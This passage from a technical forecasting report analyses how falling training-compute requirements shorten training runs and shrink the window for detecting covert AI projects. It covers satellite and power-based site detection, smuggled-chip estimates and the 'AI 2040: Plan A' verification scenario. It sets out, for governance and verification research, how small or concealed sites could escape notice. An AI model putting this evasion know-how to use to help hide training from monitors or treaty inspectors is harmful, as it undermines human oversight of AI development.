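| March 2026 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| September 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| September 2027 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

The last entry is hard to believe. With 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, a developer could train a model with one billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens. One of the small models in the EU guidelines has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 200 times as many, and nobody would expect even that model to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A rate of 60× may describe a few months of catching up, but extending it for two years implies a model that probably can't exist. Converting a projected requirement back into parameters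 and tokens is a quick way to test any long extrapolation.

The formula also works in reverse. If a developer can afford B FLOP, the capability comes within reach after

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln f years.

A developer with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 44 days. That amount becomes enough to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp after about 10 months if training efficiency improves 3× a year, 5 months at 10×, just under 4 months at 20× and just under 3 months at 60×.

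### Converting FLOP into days

The formula for estimating compute from hardware, rearranged, gives the length of the run:

training time = C / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation).

The DeepSeek run takes 44 days on about 2,500 H100s, which together sustain one exaFLOP/s at 40% utilisation. The next table shows how the run gets shorter on the same hardware. Its last two rows instead show how many H100s the developer needs to finish in 44 days.

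| | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time after one year | 15 days | 4.4 days | 2.2 days | 18 hours |
| Training time after two years | 4.9 days | 11 hours | 2.6 hours | 18 minutes |
| H100s for a 44-day run after one year | 840 | 250 | 130 | 42 |
| H100s for a 44-day run after two years | 280 | 25 | 6 | Less than 1 |

A developer can also choose anything in between, because the requirement that falls is the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. After one year at 10×, it could use 250 chips for 44 days, 1,000 chips for 11 days or 2,500 chips for 4.4 days. Anyone trying to detect the run would face a very different task in each case.

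The formula fails when the number of chips is very small or very large. With very few chips, memory becomes the limit. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and common training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, so one chip can hold about 5 billion parameters and six chips about 30 billion. Mixture-of-experts models reach this limit sooner because the chips must also store the idle parameters. Developers can work around a shortage of memory, but doing so usually slows training.

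Utilisation falls when a run uses very many chips, because each chip has less work to do between exchanges of results. If xAI's Colossus 2 reaches the planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the formula will give a training time of less than two hours for the DeepSeek run, but a run of this size probably couldn't keep so many chips busy.

Faster computers still matter when forecasting the shortest possible run. Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5× a year since 2019, and estimates that GPT-3's original two-week training run would take less than two hours on xAI's first Colossus. If supercomputer performance and training efficiency both keep improving at the same rates, the time needed to reach a fixed capability on the fastest machine will fall by a factor of 7.5 a year with an efficiency factor of 3, and by a factor of 50 a year with an efficiency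 factor of 20, at least until the run becomes too small to make full use of the machine.

### Errors in the speed of the chips

When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, it announced that up to 256 linked chips could supply "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". FP8 is an 8-bit number format. The table corrects this figure step by step to estimate training speed, using the chip's final specifications. Without those corrections, a speed of one exaFLOP/s would imply that 256 chips could finish the DeepSeek run in about 43 days.

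| Speed assumed for 256 H100s | FLOP/s | Time for 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit, with sparsity | 1.0 × 10^18 | 43 days |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, without sparsity | 5.1 × 10^17 | 87 days |
| Peak speed, 16-bit, without sparsity | 2.5 × 10^17 | 174 days |
| 40% of that, as in a real run | 1.0 × 10^17 | 434 days |

The announcement is accurate, since it includes both the format and the sparsity, but a reader who overlooks them can overstate the speed tenfold. For any part of the training done in 8-bit arithmetic, the right speed is the 8-bit one without sparsity. The format affects only the training time, because the European Commission and Epoch AI both count an operation the same way at any precision.

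Mixed number formats also distort comparisons between chips. The H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100, when both use 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's figure of about six times compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit on the A100. Versions of the H100 also differ in speed. The figures in the University of Tübingen's table imply that the plug-in card version has a 16-bit speed of 756 teraFLOP/s without sparsity, about three quarters of the speed of the version most forecasters assume.

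The same arithmetic can help check published claims. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* discusses a proposed treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a deliberately cautious limit. According to MIRI, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach it. Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s without sparsity, and would take 731 days to perform 10^24 FLOP at that speed. MIRI's figure therefore matches a run at 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves. The run would take four years at 50% utilisation, five years at 40% and almost seven at 30%.

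MIRI may have used a different calculation, since 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation also gives 731 days. If so, a developer could attain that figure, but only by doing nearly all the work in 8 bits. Either way, the run would be, in MIRI's words, "unprecedentedly long".

### Why very long runs are rare

A developer who starts a five-year run today commits to today's methods, and will probably finish later than one who waits for better methods before starting. Suppose a run would take D years if it started now, and the developer waits w years first. Better methods reduce the training time to D/f^w, so the model is ready after

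w + D/f^w years.

Let g = ln f, the continuous growth rate of efficiency. The total is smallest when g × D/f^w = 1, so the developer should start as soon as the run would take 1/g years or less.

For the 16 H100s at 40% utilisation, D is 5 years. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the developer finishes soonest by waiting 19 months and then training for 11, which takes two and a half years in total instead of five. At 20× a year, the fastest schedule is to wait 11 months and train for 4. The calculation assumes that the developer can use the new methods and leaves the chips idle while it waits.

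Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, found the same limit for a developer with a fixed deadline who wants the best possible model. Let the run start at time S and end at the deadline T. Each day of training is worth more the later the run starts, because methods and chips have improved in the meantime, so the effective compute is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S).

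The derivative of e^(gS) × (T − S) with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g. Starting later helps only if the planned run is longer than 1/g, because only then do better methods and chips add more than the lost training time takes away.

Since the halving time is ln 2 / g, the limit is always about 1.44 halving times. When chips also improve, their growth rate adds to g and the limit gets shorter. In the last column of the table, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year.

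| Efficiency factor | Limit from better methods alone | Limit with better chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10.9 months | 8.6 months |
| 10× | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 20× | 4.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 60× | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |

A run can differ somewhat from the best length without losing much effective compute. A run of length L gets gL × e^(1 − gL) times as much effective compute as the best run that ends on the same date. A run half the best length loses 18%, and one twice the best length loses 26%. Developers therefore have little reason to plan the length precisely, and many will prefer a shorter run because they want the model sooner. But at 3× a year, a five-year run gets only 6% of the effective compute of an 11-month run on the same machine.

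In their original 2022 report, Sevilla and colleagues used much slower rates. With better chips alone, the limit on training time was 3.6 years. Adding better methods, at the 1.7× a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured on images, reduced it to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget also grew about 2.8× a year, the limit fell to 6.5 months, because a developer who waited would also have more money to spend.

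That last result depends on the developer buying all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it has no reason to wait for a larger budget. It still has to fix most of its training method at the beginning, however, and in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines the two assumptions. With m, b and c as the growth rates of methods, budgets and chip performance per dollar, the best length L satisfies

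(1 + m/(b + c)) × cL + (mb/(b + c)²) × (e^((b + c)L) − 1) = 1.

With the rates from 2022, L is 10.2 months. If methods improve 3× a year and nothing else changes, L falls to 6.7 months.

Several practical problems also favour shorter runs. Progress is uncertain, so a developer may not want to tie up its chips for a year. Hardware breaks and bugs can ruin part of a run. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, its engineers could rarely go more than a day or two before a failure needed their attention, according to the logbook that Sevilla and colleagues cite. A developer that rents its chips can also wait until close to the deadline and then use many more of them for a short time, so the formula doesn't apply to a small run on rented hardware.

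Epoch AI updated the estimate in 2025. It found that training times had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 across 38 language models that were each among the five largest at release. With methods improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, the limit is 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the existing trend, the largest runs will reach it around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow once runs reach the limit, unless developers compensate by using more chips.

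The date when training times reach the limit depends heavily on the efficiency factor. If frontier methods improve 10× a year, the limit is 4.6 months, and the trend in training times reached it by about mid-2025. At 20× a year, the trend reached the limit by late 2024. Companies that kept lengthening their runs after that would have been acting against their own interests, unless they could switch to better methods partway through. This is weak evidence that frontier progress is slower than the fastest catch-up rates, but only if developers choose the length of their runs roughly as the model assumes.

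### Do developers plan this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch researchers and Harvard students, argues that they don't. It compares the model with past training runs, using 95 runs for most of the analysis. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, in 2019. That exceeds the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months with the efficiency estimate used at the time, but is consistent with all the others.

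The model does worse at predicting how developers choose their hardware. If they were trading off run length against chip quality, they would use recent chips, and within each year longer runs would use worse chips. In the data, the average run used a chip that was two and a half years old, which gave up about half of the available performance per dollar. Longer runs didn't use worse chips, except in 2016, which has only four data points.

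One good reason for this is that new generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually doesn't bring a better chip. Another is that the owner can use or rent out the chips after the run ends, which makes buying them shortly before a deadline less wasteful. Members of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, told the post's author that progress is too hard to predict to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI changed hardware while training GPT-4, and that this lengthened the run.

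The author is over 95% confident that the model misdescribes how developers chose the length of past runs and 85% confident that it will also misdescribe future choices, but still considers most of the upper limits plausible. A simple extrapolation of the longest run in each year gives about 6.6 months for 2030. This is shorter than Epoch AI's limit, but the extrapolation uses data that end before most of the recent growth in training times.

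The post's evidence is mainly about hardware, which matters little in the newer estimate. Better methods account for almost four fifths of g in the 2025 update, and leaving out hardware improvements only raises the limit from 8.6 months to 10.9. The post has no comparable test of whether developers delay runs to wait for better methods. The limit is therefore better treated as the point beyond which a run becomes increasingly wasteful than as a prediction of how long runs will last.

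The nine-month limit also applies only to developers who can benefit from new methods by waiting. A secret project cut off from outside research, or one training at a scale where efficiency improves slowly, has a much smaller g. If its methods improve only 1.3× a year and its chips stay the same, 1/g is 3.8 years, and a five-year run on 16 H100s gets only about 4% less effective compute than a run of the best length. Such a developer might reasonably choose to train for years, so the limit doesn't rule out a slow run on a small computer.

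## Estimating the time available for detection

A training run that lasts a few days can take a year or more to prepare. The developer has to obtain chips, find somewhere to put them and install power and cooling, and outsiders may notice any of this before the run begins. The detection window runs from when someone could first notice the project to when the model is finished. Anyone who wants to stop the project has less time, because they also have to confirm their suspicion and act on it.

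### The parts of the window

A forecaster can add up the stages of the project and subtract the time needed to respond:

usable window = acquiring chips + preparing a site + training + post-training − overlap − confirmation and response

The overlap is the time when two stages run at once, as when a developer fits out a building while waiting for chips.

Acquiring the chips is probably the slowest stage for a project that must evade export controls or a treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, less than half of the smuggled computing capacity has left public evidence. The total probably covers many separate buyers, so it is weak evidence of how many chips one secret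 project could collect.

Governments may know more than the public does. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, by Buckley and Barnes, describes a campaign by China's Ministry of State Security to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The campaign had been running for at least two years before the details became public, but the reporters' sources were current and former officials of other governments, who may have known about it for much of that time. The officials spoke anonymously, and China has called related espionage claims "pure fabrication".

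Preparing a site can be fairly quick if a suitable building already exists. xAI says it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 H100s. A new building or power connection usually takes longer. Outsiders can often follow the work as it happens. Epoch AI, for example, projected the size of Colossus 2 before xAI had finished it.

Training is harder to notice than construction, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Training time also shrinks the fastest of any stage, because better methods shorten the run but don't speed up construction.

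The next table shows the effect on an imaginary project whose stages follow one another. All durations are assumed and given in months. The last two columns show the durations after methods become ten times as efficient, first if the developer keeps the same number of chips and then if it uses a tenth as many.

| | Today | Better methods, same chips | Better methods, a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
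| Acquiring chips | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Preparing a site | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Training | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Post-training | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Confirmation and response | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Usable window | 18 | 14.4 | 5 |

If the developer uses the same chips, training and post-training get 90% shorter but the usable window shrinks by only 20%, so a forecaster who looked only at training time would greatly overestimate the loss of warning. If the developer uses a tenth of the chips, training takes as long as before but the usable window shrinks by more than 70%. Efficiency gains therefore threaten detection mainly by letting a developer buy fewer chips and use a smaller building.

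A developer that already owns a large data centre can skip the first two stages. In the first column, that leaves four months of training and post-training, and the response takes all four. Inspectors would need to be monitoring such a site before the run started.

### What outsiders can see at each size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examine how a hidden site's size affects the chance of finding it. They reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because inspectors can monitor a known chip equally well in a large site or a small one.

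They assume that an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about one kilowatt, so 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and cooling equipment is the main feature distinguishing a data centre from other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Visibility if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
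| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign |

Cooling towers only pay for themselves above about 5 to 10 MW, which explains the change between 10 MW and 1 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and needs a kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

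The direct evidence for the 10 MW level comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

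Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. The analysis shows that open research can find sites of that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest site that a determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller ones.

Electricity use offers a partly independent check because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. The difficulty is that many other customers do the same. Pilz and Heim, whose estimates the paper uses, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, with 70% confidence, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. The first range is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are above 1 MW, although the lower limit should strictly be 335. The United States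 also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, as well as smelters, chip factories and paper mills that run around the clock.

At 100 kW, the comparison group includes millions of ordinary American businesses. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million such customers, investigators would have 10,000 innocent sites to check, which would delay confirmation even if the method also flagged the right building.

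Sales records can also narrow the search. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has identified data centres that hold about 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

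Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 15 days. However, the chips would need about 1,000 MW of power, and a single site that large would be very difficult to hide.

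All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out, though they call their treatment of concealment very uncertain. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles to inspection and what governments do after finding a site.

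### When a capability fits into a small site

Because visibility drops sharply around 10,000 H100-equivalents, a forecaster can ask when a site of that size will first be able to train a system with a given capability. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s sustain 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and deliver about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

A capability that first requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs five times the 10^26 FLOP that Grok-3 was the first model to exceed. A 100-day training run at that level takes about 146,000 H100s and 146 MW, well within the range that satellites can find. In the same time, 10,000 H100s supply about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the requirement has to fall by a factor of 14.6 before they are enough. That takes ln 14.6 / ln f years if efficiency improves by a factor of f each year.

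The table gives the result for 10,000 chips and for other sizes, counted in years from the date of the original run.

| H100s | FLOP in 100 days | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

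A secret project that can't learn from stronger models, and so improves only 3× to 10× a year, would reach the 10,000-chip level 1.2 to 2.4 years after the original run. The bottom row is the least reliable because it assumes that the trend continues through a more than thousandfold reduction and that 100 chips have enough memory for the model.

Several other assumptions can each shift the date by one halving time, which is 7.6 months if methods improve 3× a year and 3.6 months if they improve 10×. The crossing comes one halving time earlier if the developer trains for 200 days instead of 100, which is still within the nine-month limit that applies at 3× a year. If experiments and failed runs double the compute the project needs, the crossing comes one halving time later.

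More energy-efficient chips also bring the crossing date forward, because a site's visibility depends on its power use, not its computing speed. Once chips perform twice as many operations per watt as the H100, a 10 MW site can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the crossing again comes one halving time earlier. An agreement that defined small sites by their number of H100-equivalents would not account for this change.

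After the crossing, outsiders can still find the project through its purchases or staff, but they can no longer rely on recognising the building from above.

### The chance of noticing in time

A simple model connects the length of the window to the chance of detection. If outsiders have a probability p of noticing the project in any one month, they miss it for n months in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they notice it at least once is

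P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here n should be the usable window in months, since a warning that arrives too late doesn't help. The values of p in the table are illustrative.

| Monthly chance p | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 92% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 71% |
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 38% |

Efficiency gains reduce p as well as n if the developer uses them to build a smaller site. A small site has fewer employees who might talk, leaves fewer permits and sales records, and looks more like the buildings around it. There are also more buildings to check, so a search of the same size covers a smaller fraction of them each month. If a project shrinks enough to cut the usable window from 12 months to 3 and p from 10% to 2%, the chance of detection falls from 72% to 6%. The shorter window alone would reduce it to 27%.

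For the hypothetical project above, a 10% monthly chance of detection gives an 85% chance of timely detection at the start, which falls to 78% after training becomes ten times as fast on the same chips. If the developer uses a tenth of the chips instead, the chance of timely detection is 41% if the monthly chance stays at 10%, and only 10% if the monthly chance falls to 2%.

Using several methods raises p, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If satellite images have a 10% chance of revealing a site each month and informants independently have a 5% chance, the combined monthly chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Over 12 months, the chance of detection is 85%, compared with 72% for satellite images alone.

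The model overstates the benefit of waiting, however, because it treats a site missed one month as just as likely to be found the next. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse in March will look like one in April, so repeating the same search gradually leaves only the sites it can't find. Suppose half of all secret sites have a 20% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average chance is still 10% in the first month, but after 12 months searchers will have found only 47% of the sites, not the 72% expected under the model.

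The monthly chance of detection, p, also varies between stages. A forecaster can allow for this by using a different p for buying chips, preparing the site and training, then multiplying together the probabilities of going unnoticed in each month. p is probably higher for the first two stages than for training.

### A full case: AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't require either to trust the other. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit.

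The agreement would fail if one side hid enough chips, so a supplement to the scenario estimates how large a covert effort could be. A reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by the project, quotes the supplement's main estimate: a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

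In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the same analysis as finding all but 1.5% of existing chips. That 1.5% is just above the top of the quoted interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to a central estimate. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

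In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even a small percentage of them is a large number of chips. The next table shows how long various hidden stocks would take to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world total | 200,000 | 73 days |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 29 days |
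| Median for diverted chips, as the comment reports it | 1.5 million | 10 days |
| 1.4% of the world total | 2.8 million | 5 days |

One of the plan's authors replied that the median of 1.5 million doesn't yet account for detection, which may explain why the project in the scenario is smaller. The times in the table are minimums because they assume all the chips can work together on one run.

With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the training run takes only about a month, so nearly all of the detection window falls in the year or more the project spends assembling the chips. Part of that time comes before the agreement, when inspectors have no special right to look. Governments that wait until the agreement takes effect to start tracing chips will miss the period when the project is probably most exposed.

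### Why the covert project might still fall behind

According to the plan, a covert project would be too slow to matter much even if inspectors didn't find every hidden chip, because progress in AI depends heavily on compute and the project would have so little. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

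An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. The follow-up post's best guess is that the explosion would take 6 times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Alexander reports the project's conclusion that a side with 1.5% of its compute hidden would need more than a decade.

The two figures are roughly consistent. A project with 1.5% of the compute has about 1/67 of the total. If every further tenfold reduction in compute also makes the explosion 6 times slower, the slowdown is 6^(log₁₀ 67), or about 26-fold. An explosion that would take six months with all the compute would then take about 13 years, or 5 to 22 years across the interval for the sixfold slowdown. The six months are an assumption, and the authors didn't necessarily extend their estimate in this way, but the calculation shows how much the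 result depends on the slowdown per tenfold reduction. They attribute most of their uncertainty about that factor to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

A project that needs a decade also has a much longer detection window. Even a 1% chance of detection each month adds up to 70% over ten years. If the project only aims to repeat a known capability, with a year to collect chips and a month to train, the same monthly chance gives just 12%. The case for the plan is therefore stronger when a project tries to overtake the rest of the world than when it tries to copy a particular dangerous model. A long project would also need to replace its chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that most chips fail after about five years, and buying replacements would give outsiders another chance to notice.

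The replies to readers give no single figure for the odds of detection. One author thinks it very likely that someone would eventually find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says the team is less sure. In the scenario, lie detectors and new ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data make it possible to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. These technologies may not work as well as hoped.

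### Objections to the plan

The most important objection for a compute forecast is that hidden projects may benefit from better algorithms. One commenter on the announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then give little protection. Alexander partly agrees, writing that such agreements become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware. He expects them to remain possible for a few decades at most.

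The team behind the plan replies that it also wants to slow algorithmic progress, and that methods spread to covert projects while compute does not. Partly for this reason, the scenario lets declared projects advance mainly by adding chips. Another commenter supports the team by estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, close to the share Gundlach's team at MIT found. If that's right, a small hidden project would miss most of the benefit of new methods even if it could read about them.

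The plan would require companies to publish their research, partly to remove the advantage of discovering something first. One critic doubts that governments can slow algorithmic progress by much. He imagines regulators who are too busy and divided to act on a series of small improvements, and guesses that they could slow progress by a factor of two at most. He argues that governments are better at controlling chips and factories because these are physical objects.

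Slowing progress by a factor of two would still help. If the rate falls from 3× a year to 1.7×, a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP can be trained on 10,000 H100s after 4.9 years instead of 2.4. If the original rate is 20×, the wait grows from 0.9 years to 1.8. The slowdown therefore adds the least time when progress is fastest, which is when governments would need it most.

The same critic would rather dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. He puts the odds that espionage would uncover a covert project in such a world at over 70%, and doubts that either government would try one after giving up so much. One of the plan's authors replies that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had any. He says that by 2040, a project with those chips might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and be a few years from automating AI research. He doesn't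 think it's obvious which arrangement is safer.

The chips that the agreement allows are also a danger. The follow-up post cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan adds "dry tinder", a large stock of declared compute that a government could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. Because those chips would already be installed and running, other governments would have only the length of the training run and post-training to respond, even if they saw the takeover of the sites immediately.

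## Allowing for error in forecasts and thresholds

The projections so far each used a single rate. A forecaster who isn't sure of the rate can put a range of rates through the same formulas and say how likely each part of the range is. Regulators need the resulting range of projections to decide how much safety margin to build into a limit.

### From one rate to a range of rates

Scher judged the fall to be 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, based on his own measurements and the earlier literature. Both ends are a factor of ten from the middle, so the simplest choice is to treat log₁₀ f as normally distributed with a mean of log₁₀ 20, or 1.30. The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so the standard deviation σ is 1/1.28, or 0.78.

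To project two years ahead, the forecaster adds the logarithms of the two yearly factors. The median fall is 20 × 20, or 400×, but the width of the range depends on whether an error in the first year tends to recur in the second. If each year's logarithm has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is σ√(2 + 2ρ).

| Errors in the two years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
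|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (one unknown rate, ρ = 1) | 4× | 400× | 40,000× |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 7× | 400× | 22,000× |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 15× | 400× | 10,000× |

Measurement errors mostly recur from year to year. If Scher's trend is too steep because newer models were better tuned to the benchmarks, a forecast based on it will overestimate efficiency gains every year. The same is true if the trend includes gains from distillation, or from very large runs, that a particular developer can't get. Luck is closer to independent from one year to the next. An important new method may or may not appear in a given year, and an unusually efficient model may come out just before or just after the forecast date. Scher's interval mostly reflects uncertainty about how to interpret past data, so the first row of the table suits it best.

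An error in the starting value does not compound over time. Epoch AI expects 90% of its "Confident" compute estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 in log₁₀. In a two-year forecast, this error widens the range only slightly, to between 3.7× and 43,000×. In a three-month forecast, it is the larger source of error, because uncertainty in the rate contributes a standard deviation of only 0.20.

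The fast end of the two-year range isn't believable. A 40,000-fold fall would leave less than a tenth of the 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP implied by a fall of 60× a year, and even that figure looked too low. With one constant rate, 27% of the distribution lies below 10^21 FLOP. If matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp will still take at least that much compute in September 2027, removing this part and rescaling the rest lowers the median fall from 400× to about 120×. A rough judgement about what is physically plausible can therefore matter as much as the measured rate. At the slow end, about 5% of the distribution implies that the requirement rises, which can't happen as long as developers can reuse old methods.

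The mean is a poor summary of a range this skewed. The mean yearly factor is about 100×, five times the median. If the rate is unknown but the same in both years, the mean fall in the compute requirement over two years is about 250,000×, yet the chance of a fall that large is under 4%. Averaging the requirement itself, under the same forecast, gives 1.6 times today's requirement. The two averages disagree because a few very fast cases dominate the first and a few very slow ones dominate the second. The median avoids this problem because the median requirement is always today's requirement divided by the median fall.

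### Mixing scenarios

The causes of past progress may change. A forecaster can allow for that by describing a few distinct scenarios, giving each a probability and its own range of rates, and combining them. This is less crude than using one wide bell curve. The probabilities and rates in the next table are illustrative. Within each scenario, the rate is unknown but is the same in both years.

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly factor (80% interval) | Chance of at least a 10× fall in two years | At least 100× | At least 1,000× |
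|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 60% | 10× (3.2× to 32×) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| An agreement or a shortage of money caps compute | 25% | 3× (1.5× to 6×) | 46% | 1% | 0% |
| AI systems speed up research | 15% | 30× (5× to 180×) | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| Mixture | 100% | 7.8× (2.2× to 40×) | 80% | 42% | 13% |

The chances in the bottom row are weighted averages of those above. Averaging the rates instead would be a mistake, because it gives 11× a year and a two-year fall of 127×, about twice the mixture's median of 61×. The third scenario has a probability of only 15%, but it accounts for more than half the chance of a 1,000-fold fall. A government worried about that outcome should therefore focus on estimating how likely AI is to speed up research, rather than on refining the historical rate.

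New evidence changes the weights. If compute is still growing after a year, that rules out the second scenario and leaves the first at 80% and the third at 20%. If the requirement also fell 30× in that year, the probability of the third scenario rises only to 25%, because a fall that large is not very unusual when compute is growing. A fall of 100× would raise it to 75%. Errors in measuring the fall would weaken both conclusions.

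### When to review a limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit a factor of M below the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. Better methods use up that margin after

t = log M / log f years.

A tenfold margin lasts 25 months if the compute requirement falls 3× a year, 9 months at 20× and 5 months at 200×. Under Scher's distribution, a regulator who wants 90% confidence that the margin will last until the next review has to plan for a 200× annual fall.

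*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, or sooner if something important changes. At a rate of 200× a year, a 14-fold margin lasts six months. If agreeing on a new limit and bringing it into force takes another six months, the margin has to last a year and must be 200-fold. Cutting a month from that delay reduces the necessary margin as much as cutting a month from the time between reviews.

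### Scoring past forecasts

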